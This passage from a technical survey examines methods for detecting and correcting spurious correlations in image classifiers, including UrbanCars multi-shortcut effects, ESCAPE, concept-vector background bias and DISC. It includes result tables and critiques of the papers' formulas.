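where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and the core feature and $\alpha$ is the share of images in which the background matches the class. For $\alpha = 0.95$ the background has to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the bird. For some time after training starts, every image with a misleading background then has a higher expected loss than any image with a matching one, no matter how easy the bird is to recognize.

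They train two networks to separate the two kinds of difficulty. The first is trained with increasing weight on the images it already classifies easily, which makes it concentrate on the background. They then freeze it and add the logarithm of its class probabilities to the second network's outputs while training the second. When the background already gives the right answer, little loss remains, so the second network learns less about the background and more about the bird. Each image gets a background score and a bird score, which are the two networks' average losses on that image during training. This average takes little compute and serves as a stand-in for how much an image has to be memorized. They first select images with a high background score, meaning that the background misleads, and then fill the rest of the selection with images across the whole range of bird scores.

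Standard training on the selected 10% of Waterbirds, with the two classes weighted equally, reached 91.9% worst-group accuracy. It reached 81.2% on the full data and 62.2% on a random 10%. A random 10% balanced by true group labels reached a slightly higher 92.7%, which suggests that most of the benefit on Waterbirds comes from the balance between groups. The finer ranking by bird difficulty may matter more on other data, since on MetaShift the selected images gave 79.4% and the group-balanced ones 70.1%.

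### Reading the numbers side by side

| Method and source | Group labels or substitute | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues | Labels for all training and validation images | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Equal sampling, Sagawa and colleagues | The same | 88.0% | 83.3% |
| JTT, Liu and colleagues | Labels for validation images, for tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Concept DRO, Yang and colleagues | About 100 generated pictures of the concept | 88.8% | 88.0% |
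| DFR, Kirichenko and colleagues | Labels for validation images, for fitting the last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| All-layer DFR, Hameed and colleagues | The same, also for choosing features | 90.9% | 88.6% |
| SCER, Park and colleagues | Labels for all training images | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| SAGE, Luo and colleagues | Clusters of CLIP features | 89.5% | 85.7% |
| Data selection, Fazla and Hashemi | Losses of two networks | 91.9% | not tested |

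Small differences in this table mean little. On CelebA, the 3.4 points between Concept DRO and SCER correspond to about six blond men in the test set. Standard training on Waterbirds also scores from 60.0% to 81.2% across these papers. Nearly all of them use a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights, but the scores vary because the training settings differ and Fazla and Hashemi also balance the classes. Yazdan Parast and colleagues also ran HSFM on other networks, such as CLIP, but those results would not be comparable with this table.

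A method without group labels may still draw on a lot of outside knowledge. Stable Diffusion and CLIP both learned from huge collections of captioned images, in which land and water are common categories, and Concept DRO and SAGE benefit from that. Neither Waterbirds nor CelebA can show whether these methods would do as well with an artifact that rarely appears in such collections, like a mark from one scanner.

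## What happens in UrbanCars when only one of two associations is removed

Waterbirds and CelebA each label only one spurious concept. If a correction made a network rely on a different spurious concept instead, the usual tests would not show it. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced a data set to look for such a switch.

UrbanCars has two classes, urban cars (such as sedans and hatchbacks) and country cars (such as pickup trucks and vans). Each image is a collage with a car in the middle of a background and a second object to the right of the car. Urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs. Country backgrounds are forest, field and desert roads, and country objects are cows, horses and sheep.

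In the training set the background matches the class of the car 95% of the time. So does the object, independently of the background. Class, background and object together make eight groups, and each row below stands for two of them, one per class:

| Background | Object | Share | Training images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 90.25% | 3,610 |
| Misleads | Matches | 4.75% | 190 |
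| Matches | Misleads | 4.75% | 190 |
| Misleads | Misleads | 0.25% | 10 |

The test set has equally many images in all eight groups.

### Three accuracy gaps

Li and colleagues average the groups' accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the training set, and subtract this average from the accuracy on three kinds of test images. The *background gap* is the difference for images where only the background is misleading, the *object gap* for those where only the object is, and the *joint gap* for those where both are.

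With standard training, a ResNet-50 had a weighted average accuracy of 97.6%. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower (82.3%) when only the background didn't match the class, 11.2 points lower (86.4%) when only the object didn't, and 69.2 points lower (28.4%) when neither matched. These figures imply an accuracy of 99.2% when both matched.

The joint gap is far larger than the sum of the other two gaps because, when only one concept is misleading, the other still helps the network predict the right class. Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects the groups where both concepts are misleading, so it can rise while accuracy in another group falls.

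### Labels for only one concept

Li and colleagues then gave several methods labels for the background, the object or both. Here are the results for Group DRO, for subsampling (discarding images until all groups are the same size) and for DFR:

| Labels | Method | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard training | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background | Group DRO | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
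| Background | Subsampling | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Background | DFR | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Object | Group DRO | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Object | Subsampling | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Object | DFR | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| Both | Group DRO | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Both | Subsampling | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Both | DFR | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |

Whenever a method had labels for one concept, the gap for that concept shrank and the gap for the other grew. The joint gap, measured on images where both concepts mislead the classifier, shrank in all six cases, so someone who looked only at that gap would have missed the growth in the other concept's gap.

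Subsampling with background labels cuts every group to the size of the smallest, 200 images. This leaves 800 images, half of them with a misleading background, so a classifier that uses only the background is now right 50% of the time. But the object still matches the car in about 95% of the remaining images, and it is easier to recognize than the difference between a van and a hatchback, so using the object becomes the next easiest way to lower the loss.

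Using labels for both concepts avoids this, but subsampling then leaves only 80 images, and the weighted average drops to 71.1%. The small gaps in that row are measured against this much lower average.

### Guessing the groups when there are two concepts

JTT relies on the mistakes of a briefly trained first network, and in UrbanCars those mistakes depend on when that network's training stops. After one pass through the data, the network's predictions matched the background on 82.6% of the validation images and the object on 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%.

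The consequence is clearest in EIIL, a related method that uses such a first network to split the training images and then runs Group DRO. With one pass, the background gap was −4.2 and the object gap was −24.7. A second pass changed which association got worse, with a background gap of −21.5 and an object gap of −6.8.

Some other cases that Li and colleagues count as amplification are weaker. With one pass, JTT widened the object gap from −11.2 to −13.3, but *Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) lists standard deviations of four to five points for both figures.

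### Lost support

A gap can also widen when the network relies on the concept no more than before. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proves this for a linear model in which each concept has a fixed strength $s_j$ and the core feature has strength $s_{\text{core}}$. The model classifies a group correctly exactly when

$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{matching}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading}} s_j$$

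is positive, where the sums leave out any association that a correction has removed. For example, let the core feature have strength 2, the background 4 and the object 3:

| Group | $M$ before | $M$ after removing the background association |
|---|---|---|
| Both match | 9 | 5 |
| Only the background misleads | 1 | 5 |
| Only the object misleads | 3 | −1 (wrong) |
| Both mislead | −5 (wrong) | −1 (wrong) |

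The object has strength 3 throughout. But in images where only the object is misleading, the background used to lead the model to the right class, and it no longer does. Alavi also proves that the lowest $M$ of any group can only rise as one removes more associations, so worst-group accuracy never falls in this model, even when individual groups get worse.

Both things seem to happen in real networks, based on Li and colleagues' results. Under standard training, a misleading background lowered accuracy by 17 points when the object matched and by 58 when it misled. After subsampling with object labels, the drops were 63 and 65 points, so the network had come to rely much more on the background. Subsampling with background labels changed the drop from a misleading object from 13 to 38 points when the background matched, and from 54 to 37 when it misled. The average drop rose only slightly,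 from 33 to 38 points, and most of the wider object gap looks like lost support.

### The watermark on the cartons

Li and colleagues found a similar problem in ImageNet. Many training images of the class "carton" have a Chinese watermark across the middle, often the name of a carton factory, but no carton image in the validation set has one. To test whether networks use the watermark, they added a transparent watermark to every validation image and called the result ImageNet-W.

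Adding watermarks like those in the training images lowered a ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. Watermarks in Latin letters lowered overall accuracy by only about six points, so the effect depends on how closely the mark resembles the ones in the training images. A large CLIP model that classified the images without any training on ImageNet lost 4.4 points overall and gained 12 on cartons. Li and colleagues suspect that it learned the association from the web, since they found watermarked cartons in LAION, a collection of web images used to train some CLIP models.

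They then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 to correct for other concepts. Training on images with altered textures reduced the accuracy lost on such images from 69.4 to 64.0 points. Training on images with replaced backgrounds reduced the background gap from 5.2 to 4.7. In both cases, adding a watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points, up from 30 before the retraining.

This is weak evidence of amplification. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so a six-point difference is only three carton images, and the overall accuracy lost to the watermark hardly changed. The results do show that neither correction helped against the watermark, because it remains in the edited images. Altering the texture preserves the strokes of the characters, and replacing the background doesn't remove a watermark that lies on top of the carton.

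### The last-layer ensemble

Li and colleagues' own method trains on edited images for every concept at once. Mixing all the edits in one training set can cause trouble, since an edit meant for one concept may make another more conspicuous. Their *last-layer ensemble* therefore gives each kind of edit its own last layer on top of shared features. For UrbanCars there are three:

- one for the original images;
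- one for images with a background from the other class;
- one for images with an object from the other class.

A further layer estimates the probability $P(d \mid x)$ that image $x$ belongs to kind $d$. The final class scores are the average of the layers' scores $z_d$, weighted by these probabilities:

$$z(x) = \sum_d P(d \mid x)\, z_d(x)$$

The gaps on UrbanCars shrank to −2.1, −2.7 and −5.9, with a weighted average of 96.7%. Much of this improvement comes from retraining the features. When Li and colleagues froze them, the gaps were −11.2, −9.0 and −43.3. On ImageNet, where they kept the features frozen, the loss from the watermark fell from 25.4 points to 6.2, and the texture and background gaps also shrank.

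The method needs no concept labels for the training images, but someone has to know what the spurious concepts are and how to edit each one without changing the class. Editing was easy in UrbanCars because the collages come with exact outlines of the car and the object. Li and colleagues also used validation labels for both concepts to decide when to stop training.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

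The effect persists in newer experiments. Alavi rebuilt UrbanCars and found that JTT reduced the background gap from −8.3 to −1.2 but widened the object gap from −10.1 to −16.4. Yet swapping in a random object changed only 13.7% of the network's answers with JTT, compared with 18.0% with standard training. This again suggests that the object gap widened because the background no longer helped the network reach the correct answer.

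Alavi also added a semi-transparent watermark to Waterbirds that matched the class in 90% of the training images. To remove an association, Alavi trained on images in which the concept varied at random:

| Association removed | Only the background misleads | Only the watermark misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | not listed | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | not listed | 85.8% |
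| Both | not listed | not listed | 98.2% |

In UrbanCars, the losses in individual groups are small compared with the gains in the worst group, but they can be much larger with more concepts. In a test with photographs of cats and dogs and eight artificial cues, such as a tint or a border, removing four of the associations lowered accuracy by 42 points in the groups where only the other cues were misleading.

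*Sebra*, a method by Kappiyath and colleagues, uses the order in which a network learns concepts. In their example, cows usually stand on grass in daylight and camels in the desert at night. The network learns the backgrounds first. Once *Sebra* drops the images the network has already learned, the network learns the lighting, and then the animals. The order in which images are dropped ranks them by how many spurious concepts they contain, and a second training stage uses this ranking to pull together images of the same class from different ranks. Kappiyath and colleagues report UrbanCars gaps of −6.5, −7.8 and −17.3. When Alavi reran their code, the gaps were −3.8, −14.8 and −23.2, and the object gap varied widely between runs.

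Networks with frozen features also have trouble with two spurious concepts. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on CLIP features and got 38.7% accuracy in the worst UrbanCars group. Accuracy in that group fell to 3.2% when they used PRISM, which asks a language model to name likely spurious concepts and changes the features to remove them. When they named the actual spurious concepts themselves, it was 17.7%, still lower than without PRISM.

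Mertia and colleagues suggest that removing one concept leaves part of the other behind because their directions overlap (cosine similarity 0.58). But the original PRISM roughly halved worst-group accuracy for each concept separately, from 68.6% to 32.3% for the background and from 65.3% to 33.1% for the object. If the correction had only replaced one association with the other, one of these accuracies would have improved. It seems more likely that the correction also damaged the core feature.

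Their own method finds pairs of training images from different classes that CLIP places unusually close together, without using named concepts. In UrbanCars, 94.8% of these pairs share a background type, an object type or both. A linear map then moves the two images in each pair apart, which raised worst-group accuracy to 81.2%.

### Measuring again after each correction

A trigger that checks concepts once and then corrects the worst one can make a classifier perform worse on groups it had handled well. The trigger needs to repeat all its measurements after every correction, including those that were below their thresholds the first time.

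Alavi's method, PEEL, does this in a loop:

1. Edit held-out images in each way on a list, for example by swapping the background.
2. Measure how much each edit changes the class score on average, and compare this with harmless edits such as mirroring the image.
3. Check a sample of the edits that stand out, and discard any kind that too often changes the class itself.
4. Retrain on images with the remaining edits, and return to step 1 until no new edit stands out.

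On UrbanCars, the method found both concepts in the first round, and worst-group accuracy rose to 94.1%. That result depended on exact edits. A version that proposed its own concepts and made the edits with an image generator reached 72.0%, largely because many edits failed to change the concept. In one run on the Waterbirds images with watermarks, this version found the watermark only in the second round, after it had corrected for the background.

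The choice of measure matters too. In the example with strengths 2, 4 and 3, the classifier gets every image right when only one concept is misleading, so a trigger based on the background gap or the object gap alone would never start. Alavi ran into this problem with the eight cues, where changing one cue rarely changed the network's answer because the other seven still supported the same answer. A test that counted changed answers found nothing in three of five runs, while the test based on class scores found all eight cues.

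However, remeasuring covers only the concepts on the list. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that a network may shift its reliance from a known spurious concept to one that nobody has thought to measure.

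## A person reads the bias measure and decides on the correction

A person has to write the list of concepts that a method like PEEL checks. ESCAPE, an interactive tool by Ahn and colleagues, lets a user build that list by looking through a classifier's mistakes. The user then checks how strongly each concept is associated with a class and decides whether to correct the association.

Their main example is a ResNet-50 that separates cats from dogs, based on a set of 2,600 photographs. They also made a skewed version of the set by deleting training images, such as cats on grass, so that they had some known biases to look for. In the skewed data, grass, people and jeans or sky blue are associated with dogs, while cages and red or pink objects are associated with cats.

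### From a mistake to a named concept

Work with ESCAPE has four phases: diagnosis, identification, validation and mitigation.

In the diagnosis phase, the user looks at a grid showing the number of test images for each pair of true and predicted classes. The grid highlights mistakes that the classifier made with high confidence, since its output gives no sign that they are wrong. ESCAPE then narrows the view to two classes.

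In the identification phase, the user looks for something the classifier's mistakes have in common. A scatter plot places images with similar activations close together. When the user selects a region, its images appear in four panels, one for each combination of true and predicted class. One of the two experts who tried ESCAPE on the skewed data found a region of grass pictures that the classifier had all labeled "dog", although a few showed cats. To define grass as a concept, the user tells ESCAPE to cut such pictures into segments, then clicks on a patch of grass. ESCAPE selects the ten most similar segments, and the user deletes any that don't show grass and names the concept.

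In the validation phase, a chart shows how strongly the concept is associated with each class and how much it contributes to the mistakes. In the mitigation phase, the user decides whether to correct the association and how many training images to change. The expert who had found the grass pictures chose to correct 200 of the 413 candidates.

The chart told him that grass went with dogs, but he had to know for himself that grass is only background.

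### Scoring an image for a concept

None of the images has a label for grass, so ESCAPE estimates from the activations how much grass each one contains. It uses the fourteenth of the network's sixteen blocks and proceeds as follows:

1. Average the activations of the selected segments. The result is the concept vector $v_c$.
2. Subtract the mean activation of the images from every image and every segment, and divide by the standard deviation of the images.
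3. Compute the cosine similarity between each image and each concept vector.
4. For each image, standardize these similarities across the concepts and note which concept comes out on top.
5. Combine the two resulting rankings into one score.

The second step matters because activations can share a large component. Suppose the average image has the activation (10, 10) with a standard deviation of 1 in both units, and the vectors for grass and cage are (12, 10) and (10, 12). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, so any image that resembles one will also seem to resemble the other. After the second step they are (2, 0) and (0, 2), with a similarity of zero. However, Ahn and colleagues found that the segments lay far from the images in activation space. Subtracting the mean of the images doesn't remove an offset that all the segments share, so part of it may remain in every concept vector.

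The fourth step is there because a picture can resemble several concepts at once. It gives each concept a second ranking, which contains the images that resemble it more than any other concept. Let $F_{\text{raw}}$ be an image's position in the ranking by cosine similarity and $F_{\text{ex}}$ its position in the ranking by exclusivity, both expressed as the share of images at or below it. The combined score is

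$$CA = \left(\frac{w}{F_{\text{ex}}} + \frac{1-w}{F_{\text{raw}}}\right)^{-1}$$

with a weight $w$ of 0.2 on exclusivity. Ahn and colleagues took this formula, a weighted harmonic mean, from research on summarizing the topics of texts. An image at 0.9 for similarity and 0.5 for exclusivity scores 0.78. With the two values swapped it scores 0.55, because similarity counts for more.

To test the combined score, they ranked misclassified images in four settings and checked how many of the top five and top ten showed the concept. The combined score did better overall than cosine similarity alone.

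### Association and influence on separate axes

The *between-class disparity* of a concept is the sum of its scores over the training images of one class minus the sum over the other:

$$D_c = \sum_{x \in \text{dogs}} CA(x, c) \;-\; \sum_{x \in \text{cats}} CA(x, c)$$

If $D_c$ is positive, the concept is associated with dogs. $D_c$ measures co-occurrence using similarity between activations instead of concept labels. Its value depends on which two classes the user compares. In Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with 20 classes, red and blue stripes were associated with airplanes when airplanes were compared with birds, but with trains when airplanes were compared with trains.

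*Influence* is a TCAV-style sensitivity measure based on the slope of the class score along the concept vector. ESCAPE computes it only over the misclassified images, separately for cats labeled "dog" and dogs labeled "cat".

The chart shows disparity on the horizontal axis and influence on the vertical axis, because a concept can be strongly associated with a class and still cause few mistakes. Some of Kim and colleagues' networks, for example, relied little on a printed word that always matched the class. In the skewed data, the two measures mostly agreed, and concepts associated with dogs tended to influence the mistakes on cats. Cages were an exception. Ahn and colleagues had deliberately tied them to cats, yet they had a similar influence on the mistakes on cats and on dogs. When one expert looked at the images with the highest scores for "cage", he found tiles, leashes, walls and rugs,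 all with stripes or grids, and the leashes were on dogs. The network seems to have learned a general pattern of lines that included cages. Merging association and influence into a single number would have made this harder to notice.

### Choosing how many images to correct

To correct an association, ESCAPE applies projection along $v_c$ to the training images with the highest scores for the concept. The user sets the number of images with a slider. A curve shows how much of the disparity would remain for each setting, starting at 1 for no correction, and the tool suggests a point where the curve begins to flatten. The expert said they stopped at 200 images because the curve began to flatten there.

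Suppose the disparity for grass is 30 before the correction and 12 after it. Then $12/30 = 0.4$ of it remains. But the formula that Ahn and colleagues print for this *remaining bias ratio* gives a different result:

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}}}{D_{\text{before}}} = 1 - \frac{12 - 30}{30} = 1.6$$

Under this formula, the ratio would rise from 1 toward 2 as the disparity disappears, but the paper describes a falling curve. The two disparities in the numerator are probably in the wrong order, since swapping them gives $1 - (30 - 12)/30 = 0.4$. The mistake is probably only in the printed formula, because the reported percentages of bias removed are all positive.

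The edited activations can affect predictions on new images only if the later layers train on them. Ahn and colleagues don't describe this training, which makes their accuracy results hard to reproduce.

### Accuracy before and after

They tested the correction on both versions of the cat and dog data, on a pair of classes from Pascal VOC, and on CelebAMask-HQ, a collection of celebrity faces. For the faces, the network had to predict gender, with male and female as the classes, and the concepts were smiling and eyeglasses. As a control, they applied the correction to randomly chosen images.

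| Data | Concept and class | Images corrected | Disparity removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs, skewed | Grass, dog | 200 | 50.7% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 91.5% (200 images) |
| | Person, dog | 100 | 13.0% | 91.8% | 92.2% | same control |
| Cats and dogs, original | Grass, dog | 400 | 10.9% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 87.8% (200 images) |
| | Cage, cat | 200 | 12.9% | 88.0% | 88.7% | same control |
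| CelebAMask-HQ | Smiling, female | 300 | 19.7% | 90.6% | 91.0% | 90.0% (300 images) |
| | Eyeglasses, male | 600 | 41.7% | 90.6% | 91.1% | same control |
| Pascal VOC | Straight lines, airplane | 50 | 49.6% | 81.3% | 82.0% | 81.1% (50 images) |

All seven corrections raised accuracy and all four controls lowered it. That is encouraging, but the gains are small, from 0.4 to 1.4 points, and Ahn and colleagues list no variation between runs. Even if all 2,600 cat and dog photographs had been test images, each accuracy would have a standard deviation of about half a point. (The comparison is somewhat more precise than this suggests if the test images are the same before and after.)

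These are also average accuracies. If the correction worked as intended, it should mainly have helped with cats on grass, and only the accuracy on that group could confirm this. Surprisingly, the classifier's average accuracy was higher with the skewed data than with the original data. Perhaps the test images for the two versions differed, or the skewed test set had some of the same bias, in which case relying on grass would have raised accuracy.

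The control shows that the choice of images to correct matters, but it doesn't show that the direction matters, because nobody projected the same 200 images along an unrelated direction. Removing more of the disparity also didn't reliably bring a larger gain. On CelebAMask-HQ, the eyeglasses correction removed twice as much disparity as the smiling correction but gained only 0.1 points more.

It is also odd that correcting 400 images removed only 10.9% of the disparity for grass in the original data, when correcting 200 removed half of it in the skewed data. This is probably because the images are ranked without regard to class. The images with the most grass in the original data would then include cats, and correcting those works against reducing the disparity.

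### Twenty-two people look for biases

Ahn and colleagues also ran a user study on the skewed cat and dog data. The 22 participants were students with some experience in machine learning or statistics, 13 of them doctoral students. Half of them used ESCAPE. The other half had a simpler tool with the grid of true and predicted classes and a list of images with the classifier's confidence. Here is how many in each group found the five planted associations:

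| Association | With ESCAPE | With the simpler tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cage, cat | 8 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Grass, dog | 7 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Person, dog | 6 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Red or pink object, cat | 1 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Jeans or sky blue, dog | 0 of 11 | 1 of 11 |

The differences for cages and grass are unlikely to be due to chance, while the one for people could easily be. Even with ESCAPE, participants made only 22 of the 55 possible discoveries. Almost nobody noticed the two associations that involve color, which Ahn and colleagues attribute to how weak those biases were in the data. They suggest adding automatic methods to the identification phase. *VibE*, a similar tool, uses large models such as CLIP and GPT-4 to propose groups of images and possible problems.

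Participants found these associations by looking at pictures, before they had any predefined concepts to measure, so the results support the tool's displays more than its bias measure. Some participants suspected combinations of concepts, such as black fur with no person in the picture, which scoring one concept at a time would miss.

The study provides little evidence about the quality of the trigger. When choosing how many images to correct, eight of the eleven ESCAPE users took the suggested point, two wanted to remove as much bias as possible, and one corrected the maximum number. Ahn and colleagues don't report whether any of these choices led to a better classifier. Three participants found the correction view less useful than the rest of the tool or weren't sure a correction was necessary.

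The later paper *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) includes a control for the person's decision. A human teacher compares an image with an altered version and decides whether to add the altered version to the training data. A "random teacher" makes the same decisions by coin flip. If training with the coin flips helped just as much, the benefit would come from the extra images, not the person's judgment. ESCAPE could use a similar control by correcting concepts picked at random from the chart.

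### How class sizes distort the disparity

The disparity is a difference of sums, so it depends on how many images each class has. If a dataset has 1,000 dog images and 600 cat images, and the average grass score is 0.5 in both classes, grass is equally common among dogs and cats. But the disparity is $500 - 300 = 200$, and the chart places grass on the dogs' side. If a user then corrects dog images until the disparity is zero, the average score for dogs falls to 0.3 while the average for cats stays at 0.5, which creates an association between grass and cats.

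Dividing each sum by the size of its class would solve this problem. The remaining bias ratio does not solve it, because it compares two disparities that contain the same distortion. The problem may well have affected the skewed data, since images for some concepts were deleted from one class and images for other concepts from the other, which could have left the classes unequal in size.

The scores also depend on ranks, so some training images would score close to 1 even for a concept that appears in none of the training images. Users therefore need to look at the top images before they trust the number. ESCAPE displays these images next to the chart, which is how the expert discovered the leashes.

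### Concept vectors that absorb the background

A more serious problem is that the concept vector may not stand for the concept alone. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, measured this for seven networks and the classes of two data sets. For each concept, they trained a linear classifier on the activations to mark where in a picture the concept is. They then cut the objects out of test images, pasted them onto ten kinds of backgrounds and measured how well the marked area overlapped with the object. These are some of the results for Pascal VOC, relative to the overlap on arbitrary backgrounds:

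| Concept | On a field | Indoors |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | +8.0% | −12.5% |
| Bottle | +8.8% | −9.6% |
| Train | +14.8% | −22.8% |
| Cat | −1.9% | +8.4% |
| TV monitor | +3.1% | +5.4% |

The numbers for horses are weak evidence that the vector for "horse" contains some field, because the numbers for bottles are much the same and bottles aren't usually found in fields. Most objects are probably easier to pick out against a plain field than in a cluttered room. Cats are better evidence that a concept's vector contains some of its usual background, because they go against this pattern and did better indoors. The few other concepts that did better indoors, such as TV monitors and sofas, are also household things.

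When Schwalbe and colleagues trained the classifiers on objects with random backgrounds, the resulting vectors pointed in clearly different directions. They worked better on new backgrounds and lost little or nothing on the original images. A single new background per training image was enough, so anyone who builds a concept vector can take this precaution with little extra work.

Schwalbe and colleagues did not test averages of activations, which ESCAPE uses as its vectors, and cutting out segments already removes some of the surroundings. But averages have a similar weakness if the example images share more than the concept. *ConceptBasis* (Zhou and Gerych, 2026) reports that a direction based on the average airplane picture also captures sky. Suppose the first unit of a layer responds to dogs and the second to grass. If 90% of the pictures with grass show a dog and only 10% of the others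 do, the average activation with grass minus the average without it is (0.8, 1) instead of (0, 1), so the "grass" direction is almost as much about dogs as about grass. Directions from a linear classifier can tilt the same way because, as *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) notes, the usual methods fit each concept without regard to the others.

In ESCAPE, this kind of tilt would distort the measure as well as the projection. A dog on a carpet would get a higher grass score just because it is a dog, which would raise the disparity between dogs and cats.

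Zhou and Gerych reduce the tilt by regressing the activations on the labels of 256 concepts at once, so that each direction describes what changes with one concept while the others stay the same. In the example with the dogs, this gives (0, 1). In their data, the root mean square cosine similarity over all pairs of concept directions fell from 0.171 to 0.111. This requires a label for every concept in every image, which they obtained from a language model that can process images. The regression also cannot account for concepts missing from the list.

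### The same idea in word embeddings

Ahn and colleagues got the idea of projection from research on gender bias in word embeddings, which represent each word by a vector and give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) took ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", computed the difference within each pair and extracted the main direction $g$ that these differences share. They then used projection to remove the component along $g$ from words that should be neutral, such as names of occupations. Using ten pairs makes $g$ depend less on the quirks of any one word.

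Their bias measure is the average of $|\cos(w, g)|$ over the neutral words $w$, and it was 0.08 for 327 occupations. Because it is an average, it doesn't grow with the number of words, so it avoids the problem that class sizes cause in ESCAPE.

But projection sets this measure to zero even if some bias remains. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two debiasing methods for word embeddings and found that they mostly hid the bias. Gonen and Goldberg could still recover gender from the distances between the supposedly neutral words. The remaining bias ratio may also miss such bias, since it too depends on the removed direction.

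### Meta Orthogonalization

Since projecting word vectors after training can hurt performance on the actual task, later work on text added a penalty during training instead. David, Liu and Fong (2020), in *Debiasing Convolutional Neural Networks via Meta Orthogonalization*, brought this approach to image classifiers. They train a linear classifier for each class $c$ on the activations of a middle layer, and its weights $\beta_c$ serve as the concept vector of the class. Two more classifiers provide vectors for the two values of the spurious concept, such as male and female, and the difference between these vectors is the bias direction $\nu$. The *projection bias* of a class is

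$$\omega(c) = \frac{\beta_c \cdot \nu}{\|\beta_c\|\,\|\nu\|},$$

which is zero if the two directions are perpendicular.

Simply adding $\omega(c)^2$ to the loss would not help. The vectors $\beta_c$ belong to the linear classifiers, so training could turn them away from $\nu$ and leave the network as it was. David and colleagues therefore apply the penalty to the vector that would result from one more training step of size $\alpha$:

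$$\beta_c' = \beta_c - \alpha \nabla_{\beta_c} \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}(\beta_c, \theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}$ is the linear classifier's loss. It depends on the activations and therefore on the network's weights $\theta$, so the penalty now changes the network. The penalty favors activations from which a linear classifier would learn a direction perpendicular to $\nu$.

To control the amount of bias, they pasted either a truck or a zebra into photographs of ten kinds of scenes. When only the bowling alleys had an uneven mix of trucks and zebras, their method kept the accuracy gap between pictures with trucks and pictures with zebras close to its level for balanced data. It helped little or not at all when seven of the ten kinds of scenes contained only trucks. Adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict the spurious concept and the first is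 trained to prevent this, still worked in that case.

They also tested the method on photographs of people from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. The network had to recognize 79 kinds of objects, and gender was the spurious concept.

| Measure | Standard training | Meta Orthogonalization |
|---|---|---|
| Projection bias, average over objects | −0.41 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy of guessing gender from the network's outputs | 70.5% | 61.1% |
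| Accuracy gap between pictures of men and women | 13.1 points | 12.5 points |

David and colleagues computed the projection bias with newly trained linear classifiers, so the zero does not come only from the training penalty. Gender was also harder to guess from the outputs. The guesses were right 61.1% of the time, close to the roughly 60% expected from the objects in the pictures alone. Yet the accuracy gap shrank by only 0.7 points, with a standard error of about two points on each figure.

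## A bias measure that steers the training data

With ESCAPE, a person decides which concepts to correct and how many images to change. Discover and Cure (DISC), by Wu and colleagues, automates both decisions. It scores every concept in a large bank by how much its importance varies across the training data, then blends images of the high-scoring concepts into the training images. It repeats this in every epoch, or pass through the data.

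The paper's running example is a classifier trained on photographs in which many of the cats lie on beds. It learns to treat a bed as evidence for "cat" and misclassifies dogs on beds.

### A bank of 224 concepts

The bank covers colors, textures, nature, city, household and a mixed category with animals, body parts and objects. Wu and colleagues generated 200 images for each concept with Stable Diffusion, using the concept's name as the prompt. They computed the concept's CAV from 150 of these images and 150 images of other concepts, based on the activations that enter the network's last layer.

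In a collection of real photographs that Wu and colleagues looked at, trees often appeared with people, while the generated images mostly showed trees alone. A CAV for "tree" learned from the generated images is therefore less likely to tilt toward people. Wu and colleagues list possible biases in the generator as a limitation.

The user picks the categories that suit the data. For skin lesions, Wu and colleagues used only colors and textures. For Waterbirds, they added the nature category but left out the mixed category, which contains "bird" and "beak".

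### Concept sensitivity

DISC relies on a simple observation. Every cat has the shape of a cat, but only some cats lie on beds, so the bed should be useful for recognizing cats in some parts of the data and useless in others. To measure this, Wu and colleagues:

1. train a network in the standard way and cluster the images of each class by its activations and predictions, with two or three clusters per class;
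2. join one cluster from each class into an *environment*, and shuffle these combinations in every epoch;
3. compute for each environment how a training step on its images alone would change the last layer's weights;
4. measure how far this change points along each concept's CAV;
5. take the variance of the result across environments.

In symbols, let $\omega$ be the last layer's weights, with one row per class, and $L_j$ the average loss in environment $j$. The *gradient matrix* $M_j$ and the *concept sensitivity* $S_i$ of a concept with CAV $v_i$ are

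$$M_j = -\frac{\partial L_j}{\partial \omega}, \qquad S_i = \mathrm{Var}_j\big( (M_j v_i)_{y_i} \big).$$

The class $y_i$ is the concept's *dominant class*, the one with the highest sum of scores $(M_j v_i)_y$ over the environments. Wu and colleagues print the definition of $M_j$ without the minus sign, but their proof includes it. Without the minus sign, the dominant class for beds would be "dog", because the gradient points toward a higher loss.

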